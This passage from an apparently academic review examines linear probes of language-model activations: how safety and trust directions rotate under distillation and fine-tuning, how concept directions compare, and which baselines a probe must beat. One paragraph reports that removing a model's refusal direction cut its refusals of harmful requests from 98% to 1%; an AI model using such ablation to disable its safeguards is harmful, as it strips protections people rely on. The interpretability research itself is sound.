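| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

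To judge whether a 35° rotation of the safety direction was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these by comparable amounts, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction in every model family. Distillation appears to have moved the whole representation, with no special effect on safety. Without the controls, the 35° rotation could have been mistaken for evidence that reasoning training restructures how a model represents harm.

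The probes still worked because the difference between classes can change direction without shrinking along the direction the probe measures. Suppose the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts is (1, 0) in the base model, and the probe measures the first entry. In the successor, the difference becomes (1, 0.6). The direction has rotated by 31°, but the gap along the first entry is still 1 because the added difference is at right angles to the old one. If the spread within each class is also unchanged, the old probe's AUC stays the same.

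A new probe could use both entries and would do better. The successors' own probes did score 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base models' probes had scored on the base models.

Tsatsos compares the old probe with the successor's own probe more exactly. Let d again be the gap between the two classes in units of their spread. If both classes form round clouds of equal size and the old probe is at an angle θ to the successor's own probe, the old probe captures d × cos θ of the gap. In the example, the full gap is √(1 + 0.36) = 1.17. The old probe captures 1, or 86% of the full gap, which corresponds to an angle of 31°.

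Losing 14% of the separation has little effect on AUC when the classes are far apart. The distilled Llama model's own probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. The formula predicts d = 2.09 × 0.818 = 1.71 for the old probe after a rotation of 35.1°, or an AUC of 0.886. The measured AUC was 0.897.

In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicts. Part of the rotation was probably in directions to which the probe gives no weight. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only four models, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent excess.

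The result has limits even for harmful requests. XSTest is small, and the margins of error allow for a loss of up to 0.045 in one of the distilled models. Cut-offs also carried over less well than rankings. At their default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. An auditor who reused a probe would need to reset the cut-off.

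The more important limit for trust is that the study uses XSTest's "unsafe" label, which marks requests a well-behaved model should refuse, rather than a psychological construct rated on a five-point scale. The study shows that a representation can rotate substantially while a probe keeps working, and the models it tested include the base version of the Llama model used in the trust study. It is still unknown whether the trust direction can rotate this much without breaking its probe.

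### Better answers from the same signal

Models can also improve without any clear change in decodability. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that takes both images and text, on simple diagrams of nodes joined by arrows. The model correctly identified an arrow's direction only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but linear probes could recover the direction from its activations at better than chance.

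Yoshida and colleagues then fine-tuned the model's language component using LoRA with a rank of 4, leaving the image component frozen. They generated separate diagrams for fine-tuning and for the probes, which avoids the leak that is possible in the trust study. Accuracy rose to 70.8% on arrow direction and from 53.7% to 71.1% on the number of arrows entering a node. The probe results kept largely the same pattern across layers and across positions in the image.

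The natural explanation is that the model already had the information and learned to use it. Results on questions about whether a path led from one node to another through a third support this. The probes had found only a weak signal for these questions, and fine-tuning just the language part raised accuracy by only 3 points. Accuracy rose by 12 points when Yoshida and colleagues also fine-tuned the image part, which suggests that the model had to learn to represent more of the information needed for these questions.

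Yoshida and colleagues add that the probes could have missed the change. LoRA may have altered nonlinear steps or late stages of decoding that a linear probe doesn't detect. The probes were also retrained, so they would not have detected a rotation.

If fine-tuning mostly draws on signals that are already linear, a probe run before fine-tuning should predict what a model will learn well. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with invented facts built on real ones. For the relation between places and continents, they gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the place-animal pairs, without mentioning continents, then tested it on held-out places. A model that has learned to pair Paris with the crab should also pair Munich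 with the crab, but only if it draws on information it already has about continents.

The experiment covered 70 relations in 11 models. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was tested on how well it could predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated between .87 and .92 with the fine-tuned model's performance on held-out cases. The correlation was still .70 to .82 after controlling for the model's ability to state the original facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the names were in a large text collection.

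A model's ability to state a fact mattered less. It correlated with generalisation at .63 to .74, and at .40 to .58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy.

The models' mistakes also fit this explanation. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze looked up which continent that animal stood for. That continent was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the original model's own three highest-ranked answers for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The trust study has no similar comparison of errors.

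If trust works in the same way, a model with a weaker probe score before fine-tuning should give less accurate answers after it. Qwen had both the weakest probe and the least accurate fine-tuned answers, but this is weak evidence because there were only three models and their margins of error overlapped. Trust also differs from facts about places, since a model can store which continent Munich is in but has to work out a reviewer's credibility from the text. A better test would be to fine-tune on each of the 20 appraisals and eight emotions rated for the same reviews, and check whether the probe's accuracy before fine-tuning predicts the accuracy of the fine-tuned answers.

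### When post-training changes the mechanism

Fine-tuning does not refine every representation. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, including models from the Llama and Mistral families, which the trust study also used. The direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the base model classified the instruction-tuned model's activations about as well as a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 points on six sets of statements.

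For refusal, however, the base model's direction had little in common with those of the later models. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the instruction-tuned Llama's own direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing its own direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

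The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to fine-tune three base models to refuse harmful requests. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Training on written reasoning about why a request was harmful produced the most distinctive direction in all three models.

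Tsatsos also contrasted harmful and harmless requests but found modest rotations, probably because the two studies chose layers differently. Du and colleagues searched for the layer and token where their direction had the most effect on whether the model refused, while Tsatsos looked for the layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to tell apart. Harmful content appears throughout a base model's training text, which gives the model much more opportunity to learn to recognise such content than to refuse it. Post-training seems to have mostly preserved the recognition and built much of the refusal.

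The distinction between recognition and behaviour also applies to trust. Judging whether a review sounds sincere is recognition, so a direction for sincerity may well survive fine-tuning, as the direction for truth did. Trusting the user is a behaviour, and fine-tuning may change it as much as it changed refusal.

### An experiment for trust

Researchers would need true base models to settle whether pretraining alone can explain the signal for perceived trustworthiness. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B all have public base versions, so researchers could run the PEACE-Reviews texts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. Both versions should receive the same plain text, with no question about trust, because a base model may not follow the instructions in Yeo and colleagues' prompt. If probes on the base models did as well as probes on the instruction-tuned versions,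 and clearly better than probes on copies with random weights, pretraining would be enough to explain the signal.

The second stage would fine-tune each model on the trust ratings, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. The 700 writers should be divided into three non-overlapping groups, one for fine-tuning, one for fitting probes and one for testing. Rotating the groups through these roles would allow testing on every review and reduce the margin of error on accuracy from 5.5 points to about 2.5.

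A control model should receive the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated label, such as whether a review concerns a product or a service. Its trust direction would show how much rotation fine-tuning causes regardless of the label.

Trust is much harder to decode than harmfulness, so a direction estimated from a few hundred reviews will be imprecise, and two estimates from the same model could differ by a wide angle. Researchers would have to measure that angle first and attribute only rotation beyond it to fine-tuning. They also can't rely on the old probe's AUC alone, because if it is 0.70, a 30° rotation would be expected to lower it only to about 0.675, a change too small to detect reliably with 280 reviews.

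If fine-tuning refined the existing trust signal, probe accuracy would peak at the same layer as before, the old probe would work nearly as well as a new one, and the trust direction would rotate no more than in the control model. The model's answers should also improve most on reviews that the old probe already classified correctly. If a new probe clearly outperformed the old one and the trust direction rotated much more than in the control model, fine-tuning would have restructured the signal, even if probe accuracy still peaked at the same layer.

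## Comparing the directions of different constructs

If readers find reviewers more trustworthy when they seem fair and competent, a model's direction for trustworthiness should be closer to its directions for fairness and competence than to its direction for a construct such as difficulty. A pattern of similarities that matched psychological theory would be the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for, and stronger evidence than one accurate probe. However, most of the constructs psychologists connect with trust are also desirable, and their directions may be similar only because of that.

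### What the best F1 scores measure

Yeo and colleagues trained separate probes for all 20 appraisals, the eight emotions, two purchase intentions and helpfulness, and reported the best F1 for each construct across all layers and heads. Fairness, certainty, accountability-self (the writer's sense of being responsible for what happened), goal relevance and joy scored well in all three models. Difficulty, control by circumstances and disgust scored lower. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the constructs most closely tied to trust in theory are "precisely those most robustly encoded", and in the abstract they call these results the strongest "associations" with trust.

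These scores don't depend on the trust ratings. The fairness probe is trained and tested on fairness labels, so shuffling the trust ratings of all 1,400 reviews would not change its F1. A probe for whether a review is about a car would probably score higher than all of these probes, but that would not show that cars are central to trust.

The only connection with trust is the prompt, which asked the models to judge trustworthiness. Yeo and colleagues used only this prompt, so they could not test whether fairness is easier to decode under it than under a neutral one. Such a difference would suggest that the models draw on fairness when they judge trust.

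Some constructs are also easier to decode because of how Yeo and Jaidka collected the texts. One of their six questions asked whether the product was important to the writer and why, so a probe for goal relevance can detect an explicit answer. They asked no such question about fairness or certainty.

The F1 scores are also hard to compare with one another. If a share p of the texts belongs to the high class, a rule that calls every text "high" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

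F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 for p = 0.5 and 0.89 for p = 0.8, but only 0.33 for p = 0.2. Given the class shares in PEACE-Reviews, the rule would probably do far better for certainty than for control by circumstances. Yeo and colleagues list certainty as well decoded and control by circumstances as poorly decoded. Disgust was the dominant emotion in only 2% of the texts, so its high class is probably small too. Class shares alone could therefore produce much of the reported ranking.

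Macro F1 would have avoided most of this problem, since the same rule can never score above 0.5 on it. Yeo and colleagues don't say which F1 they used, but it can't have been macro F1, because Qwen's best head for trust had an F1 of 68.8 and an accuracy of 61.8%. With two classes, macro F1 can never exceed accuracy. To see why, let a and b be the shares of texts that a probe correctly labels high and low, and e the share it gets wrong. Macro F1 is the average of 2a/(2a + e) and 2b/(2b + e). For a given accuracy a + b, this average is largest when a = b, where it equals the accuracy.

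If about 55% of the reviews are in the high class, weighted F1 can't reach 68.8 at that accuracy either, so the reported scores must be the F1 for a single class, almost certainly "high". Labelling every review "high" in trust would score about 71 on this measure. The best heads scored lower, at 66.4 in Llama, 68.8 in Qwen and 67.4 in Mistral, although their accuracy is well above the 55% that this rule would achieve. Choosing the head with the highest F1 for each construct adds to the problem, because it favours probes that predict "high" too often.

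### Three measures of association

The most direct measure is the cosine between two directions, which runs from −1 to 1. If t is the direction for trustworthiness and f the direction for fairness,

cos(t, f) = t·f / (‖t‖ ‖f‖)

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. A cosine of 0.05 can therefore be statistically significant without meaning much.

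Estimation error pulls cosines towards zero. Suppose two halves of the data give trust directions with a cosine of 0.5, and the same is true for fairness. Then independent estimates of the trust and fairness directions would have a cosine of about √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 even if the true directions were identical. But if both estimates come from the same reviews, they can share sampling errors, which pushes the cosine up. Researchers should therefore estimate the two directions on different reviews and, for each construct, report the cosine between directions estimated from separate halves of the data.

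Cross-prediction tests whether the trust probe's score predicts the fairness labels of new reviews. It uses real texts, but the result depends on how the trust and fairness labels correlate in the collection. If fair transactions usually produce credible reviews, even a perfect trust probe will predict fairness to some extent, and so will the human trust ratings. It is therefore useful to compare how well the probe and the human ratings predict fairness.

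Partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable. If x and y are the trust and fairness scores and z is pleasantness, the partial correlation is

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If trust and fairness correlate 0.50 with each other and 0.70 each with pleasantness, their partial correlation controlling for pleasantness is (0.50 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.02. Pleasantness accounts for nearly all of the apparent association.

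Pleasantness is an obvious candidate for something these directions share in PEACE-Reviews, because every participant described one good experience and one bad one. Yeo and Jaidka found that the combination of appraisals that best separated the writers' emotions mostly distinguished good ones (gratitude, joy and pride) from bad ones (anger, disappointment, disgust and regret). Directions for fairness, goal relevance and joy fitted to these texts would probably all contain some of that contrast. Yeo and colleagues had ratings of trustworthiness and pleasantness for the same texts, so they could have calculated all three measures from the activations they recorded.

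### Trust and its neighbours in GPT-J

Debnath and colleagues did compare directions, using GPT-J-6B, an older base model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which one coworker shows the concept towards another, and 100 that show the opposite. In the stories about willingness, for instance, Alice is either willing or unwilling to help Katherine with her work.

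The researchers ran each story through GPT-J and averaged the activations over its tokens. In each of the 28 layers, they took the difference between the mean activations for the positive and negative stories, then averaged these differences into one vector. Because activations tend to grow with depth, the later layers probably dominate this average.

To decide what counts as a high cosine, Debnath and colleagues built vectors for 30 general concepts, 15 positive ones such as happiness and patience and 15 negative ones such as anger and greed. Each came in two versions, Katherine towards Alice and Alice towards Katherine. They compared all pairs of these 60 vectors and set the threshold at 0.6, the 80th percentile. Then they measured the cosine between Katherine's trust in Alice and 20 concepts from theories of trust:

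| Cosine with trust | Concepts |
|---|---|
| above 0.8 | confidence 0.92, experience 0.90, reputation 0.90, cooperation 0.90, responsibility 0.89, willingness 0.89, ability 0.86, competence 0.85, commitment 0.85, security 0.81 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | reliability 0.77, honesty 0.74, predictability 0.71, performance 0.66 |
| 0 to 0.6 | integrity 0.56, fulfilment 0.43, expectation 0.22, dependency 0.18 |
| below 0 | benevolence −0.14, risk −0.85 |

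The concepts come from five theories of trust, including that of Mayer and colleagues. Marsh treats trust as the probability that the other party will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly. McAllister separates trust based on a colleague's competence and reliability from trust based on emotional bonds. McKnight and colleagues describe how trust forms between people with little or no shared history. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a mental state consisting of beliefs about the other party's competence, willingness and predictability.

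Debnath and colleagues scored each theory by the average cosine of its concepts and by how many exceeded the threshold. Castelfranchi's theory came first on both:

| Theory | Average cosine | Concepts above 0.6 | Average without benevolence and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 | 0.70 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 | 0.67 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
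| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 | 0.72 |

The last column, recalculated from the published cosines, shows how easily the ranking changes. Leaving out one concept, benevolence, moves McKnight's theory from fourth place to first. Without benevolence and risk, Mayer's theory is almost level with Castelfranchi's. Counting concepts above the threshold also favours theories that list more concepts. McKnight's theory has the largest share of its concepts above the threshold.

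The cosine for risk is weak evidence about Mayer's theory because the risk stories involve a different kind of risk. In the stories, Katherine is willing or unwilling to take a risk to help Alice, whereas in Mayer's theory the person who trusts is exposed to what the other party might do.

Benevolence is more puzzling. Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis of studies of people found that ability, benevolence and integrity correlated about equally with trust, while in GPT-J their cosines with trust are 0.86, −0.14 and 0.56. Cosines and correlations aren't on the same scale, but a negative value for benevolence still contradicts the human pattern. Either GPT-J represents benevolence very differently from people, or something about the stories distorted the vector. Repeating the analysis with stories written by another model or by people would help to show which explanation is right.

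The lists of concepts don't represent the theories well either. Mayer and colleagues took care to distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability, but the study counts both as concepts of their theory, and the high cosines of these two concepts raise the theory's score. The list for McAllister's theory omits emotional bonds, which are half of the theory. The study therefore shows which words from the trust literature have vectors similar to that of trust in one model, but it is weak evidence about which theory the model follows.

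### A shared good-versus-bad component

Fourteen of the 20 concepts exceed the threshold, which looks like broad support for all the theories. But two directions can have a cosine of 0.6 when the only thing they share is that both concepts are good. Take three invented directions in which the first entry stands for good versus bad and the others for everything else:

- trust = (1.22, 1, 0)
- humour = (1.22, 0, 1)
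- competence = (1.22, 0.8, 0.6)

All three vectors have a squared length of 2.49. The dot product of trust and humour is 1.22 × 1.22 = 1.49, so their cosine is 1.49/2.49 = 0.60. Removing the first entry leaves (0, 1, 0) for trust and (0, 0, 1) for humour, and their cosine falls to 0. The cosine between trust and competence is 2.29/2.49 = 0.92 and only falls to 0.80 after the same correction, so competence, unlike humour, is related to trust beyond both being good.

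A high cosine between two directions, however high, cannot by itself rule out that they are similar only because they share a good-versus-bad component, or valence. Two vectors with nothing else in common will have a cosine of 0.9 if valence makes up 90% of the squared length of each. The GPT-J study's design makes a large valence component likely, because its positive stories mostly show colleagues behaving well and its negative ones mostly show them behaving badly.

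The threshold of 0.6 does little to rule out similarity that comes only from shared valence. The 60 general vectors form 1,770 pairs, of which 870 join two positive or two negative concepts. The threshold marks the most similar fifth of all pairs, or 354. If all 354 were same-valence pairs, about 41% of same-valence pairs would exceed 0.6. Nearly all the trust concepts are desirable, so 41% is a fairer benchmark for them than 20%. The actual figure for them is 70%, so there may also be a specific connection, though several of the concepts, such as confidence, are near-synonyms of trust.

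Valence can't be the whole explanation, however. Benevolence has a slightly negative cosine with trust, even though it is clearly a good quality and its negative stories are about spite. The trust vectors may mainly share something narrower, such as work going smoothly. The general concepts could help test this. If honesty and competence were clearly closer to trust than happiness, peace and patience are, that would be evidence of a link beyond general goodness.

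### How much similarity is normal for unrelated concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured such a baseline for moral concepts. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on several basic concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small base model from the research institute Ai2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences for each concern, and each sentence was paired with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each concern on 32 of its pairs and compared the six probes' weight vectors.

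Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, on a test set of at most 16 sentences. The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26 in the middle layers. Six non-moral probes, built the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the non-moral ones lack, but they are far from a single direction for "this is about morality".

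The average cosine between six unrelated, non-moral concepts rose sharply, to 0.53, when Reblitz-Richardson contrasted them all with one shared pool of neutral sentences instead of giving each sentence its own partner. The directions then shared whatever distinguished that pool from everything else. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore mean that two concepts are strongly related in one design and unrelated in another.

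The non-moral probes don't settle the question of valence, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, but only one of the six comparison concepts, sentiment, is about feelings. Sentiment's low cosine with tense or grammaticality doesn't show how similar two emotionally charged concepts would be. Testing that would require several emotional but non-moral concepts, such as disappointment with the weather and enjoyment of a meal.

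Theory also predicts that the directions for the three moral concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) should be close to each other, as should those for the three that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions didn't form these two groups at any layer, and the most frequent pairing was care with sanctity. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because there are just ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10.

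A check with different texts gave more worrying results. For OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from 30 published vignettes that people had sorted by moral concern. For the same concern, the direction from the vignettes and the direction from the original sentences had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different concerns within the vignettes had a higher average cosine, 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer.

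Reblitz-Richardson counts the positive match between data sets as a replication. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, it is closer to a failure, because different constructs measured with the same texts agree more closely than one construct measured with different texts. The ratings of schoolchildren's honesty and courtesy had the same flaw. With only five vignettes per concern, the directions are noisy, and a shared neutral baseline raises the similarities within each data set. Even so, if the direction for fairness changes this much from one set of texts to another, we can't learn much about fairness in general from the angle between the fairness and trust directions in a single set of texts.

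### Comparing whole patterns

A single cosine is hard to interpret, but researchers can compare the pattern of many cosines with human data. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) uses 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on topics including empathy, mood, personality, loneliness and life satisfaction. The questionnaires divide into 16 subscales, which gives 120 correlations between pairs of subscales, such as loneliness and extraversion.

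One study tested 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned, with up to 14 billion parameters. To find a direction for loneliness, for example, the researchers gave a model an invented person's answers to all 114 questions, with the loneliness items set to their maximum or minimum and the rest random. They recorded the model's activations while it processed open-ended questions, then subtracted the average activation for low loneliness from the average for high loneliness. They correlated the 120 cosines between pairs of directions with the 120 correlations between the same constructs in humans. This is called a Mantel correlation, and researchers test it by shuffling the order of the constructs in one of the two tables.

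The cosines matched the human pattern well in the larger instruction-tuned models: .66 for Qwen 14B, .42 for Qwen 7B and .37 for Llama 8B. None of the seven base models exceeded .14. Controlling for the similarity of the questions' wording hardly changed the results.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the models' behaviour by giving each model a real student's answers to one questionnaire and asking it to answer the others as that student would. Larger models reproduced the human correlations but exaggerated them. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, the slope relating the model's correlations to the students' was 1.53, where 1 would mean equal strength. Part of the exaggeration occurs because human answers contain random error, which weakens correlations. After correction for this error on the seven full questionnaires, the slopes for models with at least seven billion parameters were still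 1.19 to 1.39.

Across the 14 models, those whose cosines matched human correlations more closely tended to show stronger exaggeration in their behaviour (r = .68, p = .008). The correlation was .69 after controlling for model size and .55 after also controlling for instruction tuning. It was .90 among the instruction-tuned models and .17 among the base models. These estimates are rough because there are only 14 models, from two families. The 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from .19 to .87.

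The base models show that behaviour doesn't depend on this geometry. The base version of Qwen 14B had a slope of 1.28, although its cosines hardly matched the human pattern (.13). Decodability doesn't depend on it either. When ridge probes predicted students' answers from the activations of Llama 8B's base and instruction-tuned versions, the correlations among the predicted answers matched the human ones about equally well (.82 and .83). But the cosines matched at −.06 in the base version and .37 in the tuned one. This is direct evidence that good probe scores for trust and fairness would not establish how the two are related inside a model.

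The probes also learned from human answers, so some of their match with human correlations may come from the labels. Hsu and colleagues found with artificial data that ridge probes tend to exaggerate correlations, particularly when activations are noisy. In an abstract for the ICML conference, they had concluded that differences in output mainly reflect how models read out their representations. In the November 2026 version, they are more cautious and say that the results don't identify a causal path from the directions to the answers.

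A Mantel correlation doesn't measure the overall strength of the relations, so it can be high for a model that exaggerates all of them. *Too Categorical to be Human* found a similar exaggeration for emotions, using ratings rather than activations. People and eight language models rated the same emotional scenarios on 17 appraisals. The broad arrangement of emotions was similar, but a classifier identified the emotion much better from the models' ratings (macro F1 of 0.63 to 0.80) than from people's (0.26). A model might likewise associate trustworthiness with fairness, as readers do, but much more strongly.

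The closest match with human judgements comes from personality traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. They counted two scales as similar if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. They then had Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three models in the trust study, respond to everyday scenarios as a character known for one end of a scale, and then as one known for the other end. They took the difference between the average activations as the scale's direction.

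For 385 scales, the two patterns had a Mantel correlation of .77 over 73,920 pairs. Near-synonyms account for little of this, since removing pairs from the same cluster of similar traits only lowered the correlation to .71. The choice of characters matters more, because Geng and colleagues picked those with the most extreme human ratings on each scale. If the same characters are rated highest for "kind" and "warm", both directions are computed from them and so reproduce some of the human pattern. On the 220 scales where both methods worked, using prompts without characters reduced the correlation from .78 to .64, which is still high.

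Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation among the directions. One resembles intellectual competence and the other warmth, the same two dimensions that psychologists in the 1960s found in people's impressions of one another. Being good can mean being competent or being warm, which correspond roughly to ability and benevolence in Mayer's theory. Correcting for valence by removing a single good-versus-bad component might therefore leave a second one in place, and trust could still look similar to honesty simply because both involve warmth.

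Geng and colleagues also applied their directions to the quoted dialogue of 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. The profiles had a median correlation of .33 with the human ratings across all 385 scales. This is a harder test than most, because the lines contain almost no trait words. However, Qwen may recognise famous characters from their lines and draw on what people have written about them. Some errors suggest that it relies at least partly on the lines. For example, the directions scored Denny Crane, a declining television lawyer who talks with great confidence, as focused and precise.

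The paper concludes that the structure of personality impressions is "latent in language", so that any capable learner would pick it up from text. This is difficult to reconcile with Hsu and colleagues' base models, which had also learned from large amounts of text but whose directions hardly matched the human pattern. The prompts may explain the mismatch, because both studies asked the model to play a person, and a base model may not stay in character. Running the dialogue test on base models would avoid this problem, as long as the directions also came from texts the model only had to read.

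## What word statistics alone can predict

Geng and colleagues suggest that the structure of personality impressions is latent in language. If so, systems much simpler than a language model should be able to recover some of it from text. The same applies to trust, and this affects how to interpret any probe's score.

Researchers usually compare a probe with chance, which is about 50% accuracy for two equally common labels. But reviews that people trust almost certainly differ in wording from reviews they distrust, and even a network with random weights, like the randomised copies of BERT, passes on some of that difference. A probe could therefore beat chance even if the model had done little more than register which words a review contains. It is more informative to compare the probe with simpler methods applied to the same texts. Each baseline below rules out a different explanation, provided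 the probe clearly beats it:

| Baseline | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and refit | Luck, including the choice of the best of many probes |
| Control task | Give each word (or writer) a random label and refit | Memorising a label for each word or writer |
| Word or character counts | Train a classifier on the counts alone | Particular words, spellings or text lengths |
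| Averaged static word embeddings | Train the same probe on averages of fixed word vectors | Fixed associations between words |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe can score by luck, as it did for the best head on a map. But shuffling also breaks the link between labels and wording, so it can't show whether a successful probe relied on wording.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task that *Model Internal Sleuthing* later used to correct the scores of nonlinear probes. Their own probes had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model that doesn't use the transformer design. In the control task, each word has the same random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe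 can only memorise it. Selectivity is again the difference between the two accuracies:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict grammar equally well, but the nonlinear one can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

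Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy on ELMo's second layer was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer and barely higher than the 96.3% on a network that kept ELMo's word vectors but processed them with random weights. Its selectivity, however, was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the random-weight network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer makes individual words harder to identify, so the probe has to rely more on the grammatical information in ELMo's representations.

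*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb, and that a simple look-up table solves it optimally. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Researchers still use selectivity, however. For example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track how 12 linguistic properties become decodable during training.

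A probe that relies on word associations will be selective. Suppose "furious" and "livid" have similar vectors. A probe that has learned to label "furious" as angry will also get "livid" right, even if "livid" never appeared in its training data. In the control task the two words have unrelated labels, so their similarity doesn't help. ELMo's word vectors had a selectivity of 20.6 even when an untrained network processed them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong if it means that the model has done more than associate words with one another.

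Each of the 700 writers in PEACE-Reviews wrote two texts, so a control task could choose a label for each writer by coin toss and give it to both texts. With a random 80/20 split, a probe that could not identify writers would score about 50%, and one that identified every writer in its training set would score about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A score clearly above 50% would mean that the probe can identify writers and might have used this to predict trust.

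### Word and character counts

A text-only classifier uses the same labels as the probe but never receives the model's activations. Tsatsos built several for the XSTest prompts, which contain the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. One used word counts, weighted to favor rare words. Another counted sequences of three to five characters, which can capture word stems and endings. A third used only prompt length.

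Text length alone predicted barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.508. Counts of single words reached 0.679 and counts of character sequences reached 0.728, while the probes on the four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. The probes therefore used information that these counts don't capture.

The probes' advantage was much less consistent on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that neither method had trained on. The character classifier had an AUC of 0.640 there, and the probes had 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.03. Tsatsos also cites *False Sense of Security* (2026), in which word-count classifiers matched probes at detecting malicious requests and both failed on new kinds of text. A probe's margin over a text-only baseline therefore depends partly on the test set. It tends to be large when the texts are designed so that the words don't reveal the label, and PEACE-Reviews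 wasn't designed that way.

### Averaged word vectors

Static word embeddings give each word a vector learned from the words that occur near it in a large text collection. "Furious" and "livid" therefore get similar vectors, whereas a word-count classifier treats them as unrelated. A word's vector is the same in every context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

Researchers can represent a text by averaging the vectors of its words. This discards word order, so "the owner trusted the mechanic" and "the mechanic trusted the owner" have the same average. If a probe on these averages does as well as a probe on a language model, the second probe's score is no evidence that the model represents who trusted whom, or anything else that depends on context.

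Averages can still register an emotion that the text never names. Suppose "nervous" has the static vector (2, 1) and "calm" has (−1, 1). The difference between them, (3, 0), is a direction from calm to nervous. Now take two invented snippets:

- "the", "pacing" and "sweaty", with vectors (0, 0.4), (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), have an average of (0.83, 0.8) and a score of 2.5.
- "the", "humming" and "steady", with vectors (0, 0.4), (−0.8, 1) and (−0.4, 0.8), have an average of (−0.4, 0.73) and a score of −1.2.

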